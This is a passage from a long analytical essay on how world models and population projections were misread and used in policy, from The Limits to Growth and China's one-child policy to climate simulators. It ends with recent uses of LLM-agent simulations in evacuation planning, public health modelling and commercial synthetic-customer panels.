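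The book's admirers misread it too. Seefried recounts that in January 1972 the editors of the British journal *The Ecologist*, who seem to have had advance copies, concluded that industrial society was bound to break down and called for small self-reliant communities. In 1989, Donella Meadows wrote in *Futures Terrible and Terrific*, in the Los Angeles Times, that people were asking her whether the ozone hole and acid rain showed that the "predictions" had been right. World3 could not have forecast either, because it had only a single generic pollutant. Even the publisher's description of *The Limits to Growth Revisited*, Bardi's defence of the book, refers to the original book's "predictions" of economic collapse.

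The mistake also appears in reference works. According to the abstract in German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, the 1972 study concluded that the world's resources would run out within half a century unless people turned to conservation.

Donella Meadows blamed bias, because nobody accused the team of being too cheerful in its optimistic runs. Opponents did choose their examples selectively. *The Limits to Growth* also projected that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if fossil-fuel use continued unabated, as the newsletter writer eoinaldo recalls in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* (2026). The measured level was close, at about 370. This projection was also conditional, and people could check it, but it never became as famous as the date for oil.

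### The authors' share of the blame

Meadows and colleagues wrote that their runs were predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" and that the exact timing of events in them was "not meaningful". They also left the vertical scales off their graphs. But they kept the horizontal axis, from 1900 to 2100, so readers could still work out the year in which industrial output peaks.

*The Limits to Growth* was also partly responsible for the misuse of its table. It called the growing-use figure the "probable lifetime" of each resource and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the current growth rate. Critics would have found the column harder to quote as a forecast if it had been headed "years left if nobody finds any more". The book also cited the table when it introduced the standard run, as proof that a 250-year supply was an optimistic assumption, so a hurried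 reader could reasonably conclude that the table and the run belonged together.

The book's first conclusion has a similar weakness. It is that the limits will be reached within a hundred years if present trends continue unchanged. The next sentence, the one a journalist would quote, leaves out the condition: "The most probable result will be a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline". In a 2022 commentary, Jacobs and Likaj also wrote that the book had forecast a collapse, but they kept the condition in a short clause, "if prevailing patterns" of resource use and pollution continued.

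The publicity made careful reading less likely. The book came out at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972, "amid great publicity", and Hecox notes that the first reaction came mainly from the popular press. According to the *New York Times* reviewers, the press agents called it a "rediscovery of the laws of nature". Within eight days *Science* ran a report headed "Hard Sell for a Computer View of Doomsday". By the autumn of 1973 the book had been the subject of at least 20 television programmes and 50 conferences, and most of those audiences never saw the equations.

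The book was also easy to skim. Freytag (2006), in *„Eine Bombe im Taschenbuchformat“?*, notes that the German edition reads briskly, with well over 50 figures and tables in 180 pages. A reader who looked only at the figures would have seen one curve after another rise and crash.

The team's share of the blame depends on the claim. Readers alone are responsible for the idea that the book predicted a collapse by 2000, because nothing in it supports that. The team shares responsibility for misreadings of the dates for individual minerals, because it published them with a misleading label. The belief that the team forecast an end to growth within a century is hardly a misreading. The team had written that growth would "certainly" stop if the present system did not change in any major way, and it published the book because it feared that the system would not change, although Donella Meadows insisted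 in 1995 that the book contained only "if, then" statements. A warning persuades people only if they think its condition is likely to be met, so anyone who issues one is also making a forecast of sorts.

### "According to the computer"

The computer made the scenarios more convincing. The introduction to *The Limits to Growth* says that a computer can trace the consequences of the assumptions "without error". This is true of the arithmetic, but readers can easily take it as a claim about the future. Three years later a student newspaper in Wisconsin, the Oshkosh Advance Titan, told its readers that waiting until 2000 to act would end in disaster, "according to the computer". Attributing the claim to seventeen researchers who had assumed a 250-year supply of resources would have invited questions.

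Seefried found that the simulations gave the book a nearly mathematical authority among people who already believed in large-scale planning. The Sussex group accused the team of "computer fetishism", meaning that people treated the model as valid independently of its builders' assumptions. Robert Jungk, a writer on the future who welcomed the book, complained that it treated the computer almost as an infallible oracle. The *New York Times* reviewers thought that arbitrary assumptions had come out of the machine with "the ring of science", and quoted the programmers' rule "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

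Anyone with a table of logarithms could have worked out the most notorious numbers, such as the 20 years for petroleum, without a computer. Yet an article on MasterResource, a website hostile to the book, mentions the novelty of the computer model and, in the next sentence, the calculated exhaustion of oil and gas by the century's end, as if the model had produced that result.

### "On schedule"

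In July 2021 the online magazine *Vice* said that MIT had predicted in 1972 that society would collapse this century, and that new research showed "we're on schedule". Other outlets repeated the story. The research was Herrington's comparison of four World3 runs with recent data, which found that the runs had barely begun to diverge from one another.

Her summary, which the Club of Rome republished that month, is much more cautious than the headline. The standard run was no longer the closest match, and she said the results did not settle whether population and welfare would fall sharply. She explained that a collapse in the model means later generations live much worse than earlier ones, not that humanity dies out.

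The headline had some basis. Herrington expected economic growth to halt within about two decades, and she wrote that she knew of no other model that had "forecast this accurately" for so long. The Club of Rome titled her article *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse*, and two years later it published *How to change the paradigm* (2023), about why the book's "prophetic conclusions" had gone unheeded. Journalists who called the scenario a prediction were using the same language as the book's sponsor.

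In 1972 Meadows and colleagues called the run the "standard run" and said that they would compare the other runs with it. By 2021 its name had also changed, to "business as usual", which sounds like a description of the world as it is. The run assumes a particular stock of resources, and a particular rise in the cost of extracting them, that nobody could have measured, but Herrington wrote that it rested on historical averages "without any assumptions". She called the run with twice the stock "business as usual 2", so a reader who hears that the world is following business as usual can't tell whether growth is supposed to end because of resource scarcity or pollution.

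Climate researchers have had the same trouble with a scenario called SSP5-8.5, which assumes very high emissions throughout this century. Many of them now consider it implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper and governments have adopted climate policies. As eoinaldo points out, it was a legitimate extreme case that people gradually came to treat as the baseline forecast, and a newspaper article in 2026 still relied on a commentary based on it for some of its claims.

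## How governments used world models

Officials saw the same graphs as journalists, but they could respond with taxes, targets and laws. On 9 February 1972, before *The Limits to Growth* was published, Sicco Mansholt, the Dutch European Commissioner for agriculture, wrote to the Commission's president, Franco Maria Malfatti. He suggested that they spend their last year in office planning an economy that no longer aimed at growth.

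### Mansholt's letter

Mansholt (1972) worked from a draft that the MIT team had finished in July 1971. He admitted that nobody yet knew how exact the calculations were, but he thought their "general line" was clear enough for the Commission to build on. Several of his conditions for a stable world, such as longer-lasting machinery, match those in the MIT team's stabilised run.

His proposals went much further. A "European central plan" would aim for "gross national utility" instead of the highest possible national product. Goods made by clean, recycling methods would earn a certificate and a reduction in value-added tax. Certified imports would enter duty-free, while importers of other goods would pay the difference in production cost plus a penalty. Car owners would pay a heavy tax for a car's first five years, less for the next five, and nothing after that. He also suggested ending assistance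 for large families.

World3 could not have produced any of these instruments, because it has no countries, trade or taxes. Mansholt took from the model a reason to act and a list of things to change, but his choice of instruments came from his own politics. His letter obscures this distinction by citing numbered runs of the MIT report beside his suggestions for European policy. He also wrote that world population would reach 7 billion by 2000 if nothing was done, a billion more than in the published reference run.

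The economist Martínez (2011) credits Mansholt's letter with opening the European debate. Georges Marchais, the French Communist leader, publicised it that spring while campaigning against the enlargement of the European Community, and Raymond Barre, the commissioner for economic affairs, argued against its conclusions. Mansholt became president of the Commission within weeks and served the few months left in its term, but the central plan never became policy. The Brussels Times' *The European Green Deal 50 years ago* links the letter to the EU's present climate programme but calls it "long-forgotten", which makes direct influence unlikely.

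### Agencies whose numbers disagreed

In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter asked the Council on Environmental Quality and the State Department for a one-year study of the world's population, resources and environment up to 2000. *The Global 2000 Report* took three years. Its staff used the forecasting models that federal agencies already had rather than building a new world model, reasoning that actual decisions were based on these forecasts. Where it was easy, they fed the results of one agency's model into another's.

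The parts of the report contradicted one another. Two years later, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment listed the contradictions in *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982). The price of wheat fell by 0.6 per cent a year in the model of national incomes but rose by 2.1 per cent a year in the food model. Over ten years, those trends would make wheat 6 per cent cheaper in one part of the report and 23 per cent more expensive in another. The price of oil held steady in the early 1980s in the income model but rose by 5 per cent a year in the energy model.

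The population forecasters assumed that birth rates in poor countries would fall as living standards improved, but their colleagues forecast only marginal improvements in those countries, and declines in some. The models also allocated the same water to both farms and energy plants, and the same oil to vehicles, power stations and chemical works. This double counting understated future scarcity, so the gloomy conclusions may have been too mild.

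The study's staff found most of these faults and published them. They said the agencies could not give the president a consistent set of projections, and they declined to call any single number highly probable. But they stood by the general forecast that the world in 2000 would be more crowded and more polluted, with hundreds of millions of people no better fed. An editorial in *Science* complained that the report revealed more about how the federal government worked than about the future. The finding about the government was valuable, because agencies had been basing billion-dollar programmes partly on these projections as though they were consistent with each other.

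A follow-up proposed remedies in January 1981, the month Carter left office, but the Reagan administration showed little interest. Critics trace one law to the report, and the link is doubtful. The Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences*, a hostile account from a conservative think tank, cites economist Gale Johnson's view that the report helped pass the 1981 Farm Bill. The bill fixed price supports years in advance in the belief that food prices would keep rising, but prices then fell.

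According to the Heritage account, the report had predicted that food prices would rise by 5 per cent a year from 1970 to 2000, which would more than quadruple them. The congressional analysts describe a projection of "at least a doubling", which requires a rise of only 2.3 per cent a year. Farm-state legislators also had their own reasons to want price supports, so the report may have given them an argument for a bill they would have passed anyway.

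### What Congress's analysts thought the models could support

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reviewed World3, the regional model of Mesarovic and Pestel, the Bariloche model, a United Nations model and Global 2000. Its analysts approved of global models on the whole. They thought the models could test whether assumptions were consistent, give estimates of the right order of magnitude, and show what was likely if stated conditions held. The models could not predict precisely, and most contained little or no politics, so they were no guide to short-term events that politics might decide. The analysts did not think a model should be the main basis for any decision.

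They gave two reasons for this caution. No generally accepted test existed for whether a model was realistic, and the findings followed closely from what the builders had put in. With few exceptions, only models whose builders had included limits on food or energy predicted trouble with them. Forecasts of world population in 2000 ranged only from 5.8 to 6.5 billion, because most of the mothers were already alive, but estimates of the level at which population would stabilize ranged from 8 to 14 billion.

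The United Nations used a world model to test whether its goals for poor countries were consistent. It had set growth targets for these countries in 1970, and later wanted to cut the gap in average income between rich and poor countries from 12:1 to about 7:1 by 2000. The economist Wassily Leontief and his colleagues put the growth targets into a model of 15 regions and 45 economic sectors whose accounts had to balance. In the model, the gap stayed at 12:1 because population in the poor countries grew too fast. Narrowing it to roughly the desired level would have required growth of about 7 per cent a year across the developing world.

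This result was useful, and accepting it did not require believing a forecast, because it showed only that two official aims were incompatible. But the published study emphasized a more optimistic conclusion, that no physical barrier prevented faster development, and some newspapers reported that the model had discredited *The Limits to Growth*. The UN's documents gave much less attention to the run that continued existing trends, in which income gaps widened.

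Military planners adopted a world model too. Mesarovic's team had shown its model to prime ministers and other officials in at least 18 countries, and former team members adapted it for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Joint Chiefs' planners set up four "future worlds", ranging from a loose continuation of the Cold War to a spread of power among many countries, and intended to use the results in their 1982 long-range appraisal. They also split the model's regions into smaller ones, although many of these lacked reliable data. The congressional analysts describe the model's introduction into planning but name no military decision that it changed.

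They thought the main obstacles were within the government itself. Each agency had its own programmes to defend and used projections to support its side in budget fights. By the time a model was ready, the officials who had asked for it had often moved on or lost interest.

### Population projections in China

China's leaders relied far more on a projection than any government described so far. From 1980 they tried to limit almost every couple to one child. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced the scientific case for that rule to ideas associated with *The Limits to Growth*. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), she argued that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, although the American press had presented it as the work of a repressive communist regime.

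The main figure is Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. In the spring of 1975 he arrived unannounced with a Chinese delegation at the technical university in Twente, in the Netherlands. Geert Jan Olsder, a young mathematician, showed him round, ran out of things to say, took him for a beer and described his group's research on population. Their problem, inspired by the Club of Rome's concerns, was how an island with no migration should correct an undesirable age structure, such as too many old people. Waning interviewed Olsder almost fifty years later for *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*.

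Olsder worked in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, which engineers use to guide rockets. Applied to people, it starts from ordinary demographic bookkeeping. Each year everybody who survives gets a year older, and the number of births is

$$\text{births} = \beta \sum_a h_a w_a$$

Here *w*<sub>a</sub> is the number of women aged *a*, *h*<sub>a</sub> is the share of her children that a woman typically has at that age, and β is the number of children per woman. A demographer estimates β, while a control engineer treats it as a variable to set and looks for the value that brings the population to the target.

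Over a century, the value chosen for β outweighs everything else. If generations are 28 years apart and 96 per cent of girls live to have children, three children per woman will more than triple yearly births in a hundred years. With two, births fall by about a fifth, and with one they fall to a fifteenth of their starting level.

Song's group warned that China was heading for 4.26 billion people by 2080. According to a commentary in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), that figure pushed the leadership to act. In 1980 Song and a colleague had also calculated that the population would pass 3 billion by 2050 if women kept having three children each. Growth from 3 to 4.26 billion in thirty years is about 1.2 per cent a year, roughly what three children per woman produces, so the 2080 figure appears to rest on the same assumption.

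The arithmetic was probably sound, but the assumption of three children per woman was already out of date. Chinese women were having nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by the end of the decade. The projection held the rate at three, as if it had suddenly stopped falling.

The population target was even weaker. China already had nearly a billion people when Song's group put its ideal population in about 2080 at 700 million or less. To meet that target by that date, the equation requires closer to one child per woman than two. It can't show whether 700 million is the right number, and it leaves out parents' desire for a son or need for someone to farm the land.

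This was hard to dispute in 1979. Liang Zhongtang, a self-taught demographer, met Song that year at a conference in Chengdu. He told the American radio programme Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a hundred years of population within an hour, when hardly anyone had a computer. Liang watched the head of the State Council's family planning office become absorbed in the demonstration and guessed that the leaders would accept Song's methods.

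He objected that farmers would not comply, that the workforce would shrink, and that one young adult would have to support two parents and four grandparents. Song's equations could have shown that last problem, since they follow every age group. The one-child rule later helped create a surplus of old people, the same problem Olsder's islanders had wanted to solve.

The data were also poor. China had not held a census since 1964, as Chatham House's *Flipping the baby switch* notes. Greenhalgh told Marketplace that Song had used the same formulas for people as for missiles and changed only the inputs.

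Scholars disagree about how much Song's projections influenced the one-child policy. Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, argues that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work and persuaded the leaders that his solution was the only way out, though she adds that his intervention helped by breaking a political deadlock. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, attribute the policy mainly to politics. They argue that Song's projections gave the leaders a "scientific-sounding justification" for something they wanted anyway. Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted faster growth in income per person and were already considering a one-child rule in 1978, and Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth policy, pushed for it.

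China had also been limiting births by force since the early 1970s, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Local officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. A book summarised by the Harvard-Yenching Institute instead attributes the fall in births mainly to voluntary compliance. The medical records fit coercion better, because insertions of contraceptive coils more than doubled between 1971 and 1973, and sterilisations and abortions rose in the same bursts. If compliance was voluntary, there was even less need for the harsher one-child policy that followed.

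Olsder believes that the policy would have come without him, perhaps at another time or in a slightly different form. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but the record from the 1970s supports him on birth control in general. The projections seem instead to have influenced the choice of one child over two and the speed of the decision. The two-child alternative was realistic. Whyte and his co-authors cite research showing that two widely spaced children per couple could have brought fertility to about replacement level, at which each generation just replaces itself.

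Officials enforced the new rule brutally. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. Fertility dropped briefly, rebounded, and then fluctuated for most of the decade. At least 70 per cent of the decline in fertility between 1970 and the 2010s happened before the rule existed.

Officials later defended the one-child policy with a second projection. A study for the birth-planning commission fitted a straight line to the birth rates of 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and the actual births as 338 million "prevented" births. Spokesmen then raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the policy with the results of the earlier campaign.

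Whyte and his co-authors compared officials' straight-line projection of China's birth rate with 16 countries that had similar rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits on births. By 1998 those countries averaged 22 births a year per thousand people, while the projection gave China 28. The projection therefore made China's limits look more effective than the comparison suggests. Nobody can observe the results of a policy that wasn't tried, which also makes simulations of AI rules hard to score.

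The idea of a fixed limit on population reached China from the Club of Rome's circle, along with a mathematical method for steering towards that limit. World3 itself played no part, and the Club did not recommend a one-child rule to China.

### The more successful cases

Argentine researchers built the Bariloche model to show that the world could meet everybody's basic needs. They prepared an expanded version for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work and employment. Delegates to the ILO's World Employment Conference in Geneva in 1976 welcomed it and formally adopted basic needs as a major goal of development. The Office of Technology Assessment called the Bariloche model by far the most popular global model among scientists and officials in the Third World.

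Its most useful result was that most of the world could meet basic needs within about a generation if each region shared its income equally. Under the existing distribution, poor countries would have needed to grow 10 to 12 per cent a year to do so in the same time, which the team considered impossible. This gave delegates a reason to discuss who benefited from growth as well as how much there was.

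The congressional analysts also noticed that the team claimed more than its model showed. The team concluded that all of humanity could have an adequate standard of living in little more than a generation, but Asia never reached that standard in the main run. The idea of basic needs also owed little to the model, because ILO missions to countries such as Colombia and Kenya had been moving towards it since the start of the decade. It didn't last long as a policy goal, because the debt crises of the 1980s pushed it aside.

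International Futures has lasted longer. Barry Hughes, a political scientist who had worked with Mesarovic, built it to find out why the world models of the 1970s disagreed. It could take on the features of the other models and imitate their behaviour, which made it easier to see which features caused the differences. The model, now at the University of Denver, has grown to cover well over a hundred countries, with linked modules for population, economics, education, health, energy and government, and anyone can run it for free. The US National Intelligence Council used it in its Global Trends reports, including Global Trends 2030.

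Those reports give incoming administrations a long-term outlook, and the model supplies consistent numbers for several alternative futures. This is close to the role the congressional analysts recommended in 1982. Any benefit from this use is nearly impossible to detect, because a background report seldom leads to one identifiable decision.

The clearest successes are two climate simulators, C-ROADS and En-ROADS. The non-profit Climate Interactive built them with the firm Ventana Systems and John Sterman, the MIT professor whose comparison of epidemic models appeared earlier. Both are based on Forrester's system dynamics. C-ROADS adds up countries' pledged emissions and calculates within seconds how much carbon dioxide will build up and how far the world will warm by 2100. En-ROADS lets users change policies such as a carbon price or a tax on coal.

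Carbon dioxide keeps building up in the air even when emissions hold steady, just as a bath keeps filling if the tap runs twice as fast as the drain. Sterman found in experiments that even MIT graduate students often thought steady emissions would keep the amount in the air steady. The tools address this mistake by letting people test the assumption. A C-ROADS user can enter steady emissions and watch the level rise.

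Analysts in the US State Department used C-ROADS during the climate negotiations around the 2009 Copenhagen summit. They added up the pledges on offer and found that these fell well short of the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Like the UN's check on its growth targets, this compared one set of official commitments with another. The result also depends on a part of the model that is unusually easy to check, since it can be compared with measurements of the air and with the large climate models. A panel of outside scientists, led by a former chair of the UN's climate science body, reviewed the model.

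The best evidence of a benefit comes from World Climate, a role-playing exercise. Participants act as national delegations, negotiate pledges, use C-ROADS to project the effects, and negotiate again. Researchers surveyed 2,042 people in eight countries before and after a session. Participants gained knowledge, felt more urgency and said they were more willing to act. Gains in urgency were associated with greater willingness to act, but gains in knowledge were not. The follow-up surveys came soon after the session and measured intentions, which often fade. Most participants also had no role in real negotiations.

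### Why some uses opened a debate and one closed it

| Case | What officials wanted from the model | Who could contest it | Effect on debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansholt's letter, 1972 | A reason to change Europe's economic aims | Other commissioners and the press, without the equations | Opened one |
| UN model, 1970s | A check on growth targets | Economists and member governments | Opened one, though publicity favoured the good news |
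| Song's projections, 1979–80 | A number for a compulsory birth limit | A few scholars without computers | Largely closed one |
| Global 2000, 1980 | A warning, and a test of agencies' forecasting | Congress and any reader of its technical volume | Opened one |
| Bariloche model, 1976 | Proof that a stated goal was feasible | Rival modellers and conference delegates | Helped a goal onto the agenda |
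| International Futures | Consistent numbers for long-range reports | Anyone who runs it | Informs one, with no single decision attached |
| C-ROADS and En-ROADS | A quick way to add up pledges and try out policies | Any user who changes the inputs | Opened one among users |

Whether the equations were open explains less of this than one might expect. Mansholt's colleagues had never seen World3's equations, yet they argued freely about his letter because he had asked for a discussion and they had the power to refuse him. Song's equations were mostly standard demography. His critics could have understood them but could not rerun them, and the officials he convinced could impose the result on people who had no say.

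Accuracy doesn't explain it either. Following age groups forward in time is one of the more dependable calculations in social science, at least for a couple of decades, yet it lent authority to the most harmful policy of the seven. Readers of Global 2000 learned something true about their government, even though the report relied on a patchwork of models that gave different prices for wheat.

The purpose matters more. In most of the useful cases, officials were testing whether plans added up or showing that a declared goal was possible, and a mistake would only have wasted some time. China's leaders turned a single number from a projection into a rule for hundreds of millions of families, and a mistake there meant forced abortions. The projection also seemed to leave them no choice, because a target of 700 million ruled out two children per couple before anyone had asked what enforcing one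 child would involve. By contrast, a user of En-ROADS who dislikes a carbon price can set it to zero and try something else.

There is little evidence that world models improved decisions. Officials used the models, and some learned from them, for example that their pledges or targets did not add up. But nobody can rerun the Copenhagen summit without C-ROADS to see whether it would have gone worse. Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, comes closest to such a comparison. In 1984 Liang persuaded the leadership to let couples there have two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births. According to Liang, the county's birth rate was below the national average in the 2000 census.

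## How simulated AI societies are being read and used

Governments have had fifty years to find uses for world models but only about three to find uses for societies of language-model agents, and few of those uses are well documented. The fullest account is about an evacuation plan. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with emergency planners at an American university, who changed their volunteer training and procedures as a result.

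### An evacuation plan for a graduation ceremony

The planners prepare the campus for storms, floods, shootings and large events. They usually started from last year's plan and improved it through discussion, and after each big event they wrote an after-action report on what had worked. They knew about computer evacuation models but had never used one because they doubted the models captured enough detail about their institution. Five of them began working closely with the researchers in May 2024 but did not promise to adopt anything.

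Interviews suggested that their main worry was misinformation spreading online during an emergency, so the researchers simulated that first. The project then went through five versions.

| Version | Agents | What it simulated | How the planners responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students online reacting to a lockdown announcement | Doubted that anyone could check it |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Listed what was missing, such as aisles, accessible routes and volunteers |
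| 3 | 3,000 | The university's own stadium in severe weather, with volunteers guiding the crowd | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| 4 | About 13,000 | The same stadium with students' families | Judged that it matched an ordinary ceremony |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Storms and bomb threats, with different exits, announcements and volunteer positions | Adopted two changes and began to review a third |

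The first version failed because the planners had no record of what students said in private chat groups, or what people overseas said, during past emergencies. The team switched to the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year in a stadium where anyone can watch the crowd.

In the final system, the language model GPT-4.1 chooses each agent's destination and writes its messages to friends and family. A program with fixed rules then moves the agent through the crowd. After a bomb threat, one agent may head straight for an exit while another looks for its parents.

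The planners watched 3,000 agents leave and noticed that jams formed well before the exits, at points where students heading for distant gates ran into one another. They concluded that volunteers should step in earlier along the route, and added recordings of the simulation to volunteer training before the May 2025 ceremony.

They did this before anyone had compared the simulation with a real ceremony. The simulation used to train the volunteers included no families. When the researchers attended the ceremony in May, they found that relatives and friends made up more than half of the crowd, and the worst congestion formed near the family seating as students tried to reach them.

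After the researchers added families, the planners judged that the simulated crowd behaved as the real one does every year. One planner said the simulation had reproduced the 20 minutes an ordinary exit takes. As with the refitted World3, this is weaker evidence than a prediction, because the researchers had already watched the real crowd when they rebuilt the model.

For the fifth version, the team measured how long 80 per cent of the agents took to leave. Moving the volunteers made little difference, which weakens the conclusion the planners drew from the third version. Opening an unused exit at the north-western corner cut the time by 23 per cent, and helped in both storms and bomb threats unless the threat was near that exit. A planner proposed another exit behind the stage, but the simulation showed a smaller gain and the team dropped the idea.

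In this case the planners changed some of their decisions. They now train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place, and they have separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The new exit went to a formal feasibility review. The police take command in a bomb threat or a shooting, so the planners could not fully carry out some of the changes.

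Li and colleagues did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer, or compare their system with a conventional evacuation model. A conventional model might well have found the useful exit too, since that result depends heavily on the shape of the stadium and the rules of movement. The strongest argument for the language model is that agents could react to the wording of an announcement and look for their relatives. But a planner, rather than the agents, pointed out the importance of families after watching a version that had none, and the real ceremony confirmed it.

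One of the three lessons Li and colleagues draw from the project is to start with a scenario that users can check, then extend trust to cases nobody can observe. This got the planners interested, but the researchers acknowledge a risk. A relaxed crowd leaving a ceremony shows how people move through the stadium, but a frightened crowd may behave differently.

Another lesson is to show people early versions, mistakes included. The planners had not mentioned wheelchair ramps or relatives in their interviews, but they noticed at once when a simulation left them out. This is probably the most transferable lesson, and the simulation only has to be specific enough for people to correct, even if it is inaccurate.

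The researchers also advise letting the simulation and the users' questions develop together, and focusing on decisions the users have the power to make. They expect this approach to suit hospital staffing or transport disruptions, where a routine version of the event recurs and the results translate into practical steps. They are more doubtful about national security and the governance of online misinformation, which have no stable baseline and no single body in charge. Rules for the most advanced AI systems have the same two problems.

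### Five million simulated New Zealanders

A simulation of a whole country can't query a language model for every resident because it would cost too much. AgentTorch, software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead queries the model about types of people, as *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains.

In the drone town, a modeller might divide the 10,000 adults into ten types by sex and age. The program asks the language model several times whether a woman in her late sixties would sign the petition. If the answer is yes seven times out of ten, each woman of that type has a 70 per cent chance of signing. For two decisions, this takes 20 questions, each repeated a few times, instead of 20,000. The disadvantage is that the retired nurse who can't sleep is as likely to sign as a woman of her age who enjoys watching the drones.

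Chopra and colleagues used this method to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The language model decided whether each type of person would stay at home and whether to go to work, given the local case numbers, the length of the pandemic and any government payment. Those decisions changed who met whom, which changed the number of infections in the next prompt. Ordinary formulas calculated infection and unemployment. The researchers tuned the formulas to real data, so a good fit to the record would partly reflect the tuning.

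In February 2025, Chopra's *New Paper at AAMAS 2025* announced a partnership with New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research to simulate the country's five million people. Chopra wrote that the system was "actively supporting" the national response to H5N1 bird flu. The institute, now called PHF Science, had made more modest claims eleven weeks earlier in *The future is now* (2024), which describes most uses of the platform as possibilities and calls the public version a demonstration "not implemented for a specific use case". The piece gives measles as its one practical example and does not mention bird flu.

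The platform is now called ALMA. In January, McBeth (2026) reported in *Digital twin maps NZ population for public health planning* that researchers had used it with public health agencies to study measles. Neither that report nor the institute's own statement in May, *ALMA digital twin lets New Zealand test ‘what‑if’ scenarios before they happen* (PHF Science, 2026), mentions any decision that ALMA changed.

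The institute's measles modelling did reach ministers, and the documents show how its figures changed on the way. In March 2024 officials told the health minister that the institute had "predicted" an outbreak peaking at 80 to 90 cases a week if vaccination rates stayed the same. An appendix to the same briefing, in the Ministry of Health's *Measles Outbreak Preparedness* (2024), describes a preliminary scenario that covered one district, Counties Manukau, and left out quarantine and school closures. When the ministry released the papers in October 2024, the NZ Herald applied the upper figure of 90 a week to the whole country and warned that the next outbreak would be "far worse" than the one in 2019.

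*An AI-enabled Agent-Based Model and Its Application in Measles Outbreak Simulation* (Zhang, Orsi and Chen, 2024) reports that that district alone had 91 cases in its worst week of 2019. The newspaper therefore illustrated a far worse national epidemic with a figure that described roughly the same outbreak happening again in one district. The officials' summary had left out that the model covered only that district, and the newspaper had no reason to add it.

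Zhang and colleagues worked at the institute, and their model is probably the one behind the briefing, since it covers the same district and outbreak. None of the steps they describe uses a language model. Neural networks adjust the infection and contact rates until the simulated cases resemble the reported ones. The modellers had no firm evidence of how many infected people obey the instruction to isolate, so they set the share by hand at 60 to 80 per cent. Even after fitting, the model produced 1,167 cases where officials had counted 1,024, and it understated infections among Pacific people by more than 15 per cent. That understatement would matter if the ministry used this model, because the briefing compared vaccinating everyone with concentrating on Māori and Pacific communities.

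A later summary of the modelling went to another health minister in May 2025. That October, RNZ's *Measles spread modelling considers 150 cases a week possible* (2025) put the pessimistic scenario in its headline. The article explained that a peak of about 100 was more likely and that the institute did not regard the work as a forecast. The outbreak then under way ended with 48 cases, according to Health New Zealand's *Measles outbreak over but heightened risk remains*. The scenario assumed that the virus took hold, which did not happen in this outbreak, but anyone who remembers only the headline could call the model a failure, as people did with the oil dates of 1972.

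The modelling does not seem to have changed any decisions. It suggested that a 5 per cent rise in vaccination could halve the number of cases, but officials were already aiming for 95 per cent coverage, and the recommendations in the 2024 briefing do not mention the model.

### Companies that sell simulated customers

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, now runs Simile, a company that sells simulated people to businesses. One customer, the pharmacy chain CVS Health, questioned 400,000 AI "twins" of real people to learn why patients don't take their medicine. The Star's article on this, *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), first published in the *New York Times*, does not say what CVS learned or did afterwards. CVS's investment arm also owns shares in Simile, so CVS's use of the product is weaker evidence of its quality than use by an unconnected customer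 would be.

Simile began with two-hour interviews of 1,000 people and later added data on a few million more from the polling company Gallup and others. Its head of product says it is 85 to 99 per cent accurate, depending on the question and the population. The Star does not explain how the company measures accuracy, which matters because some measures give high scores to poor copies, as the drone town's ratings showed earlier.

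Simile charges partly by the number of agents. "The larger the panel, the higher the price," Park said. A larger panel is worth paying for in a survey of real people, where a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points and one of 400,000 has a margin of about 0.15. But that calculation assumes that respondents' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model share its errors, so a larger panel mostly gives a more precise estimate of the model's answers. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a test in which general-purpose models missed real American poll results by between 4 and 23 points. Simile's system may do better, but a larger panel would not by itself remove that kind of error.

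Aaru, a rival, builds its agents from records of behaviour such as card purchases and food orders. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, it also gives each agent the news such a person would probably read. Its co-founder Ned Koh argues that behaviour is better evidence than surveys because people misreport what they do. In *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026), he cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 82 per cent of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after an inheritance. Koh put the real figure at 20 to 30 per cent. Aaru's agents, without access to the survey's results, produced a figure of about 40 per cent.

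The agents were closer than the people, though still at least 10 points too high. This is only one question, chosen by the seller, but it answers a common objection to using agents as stand-ins for people, because agreement with a survey isn't always the right target. Aaru offers prospective clients the same kind of blind re-run on one of their own old surveys, a sensible test for any public agency to demand before buying. The company's record on elections is mixed. It says that it came within 2,000 votes in a New York mayoral contest, but *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (Mendoza, 2024) found that most of its predictions in the 2024 presidential race were wrong.

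Roytburg also mentions that the drinks company Spindrift launched a still tea after working with Aaru. Nobody outside Spindrift can tell whether it would have done so anyway. Neither article describes any change made by the other clients named in them, which include McDonald's, Bayer and Deloitte.

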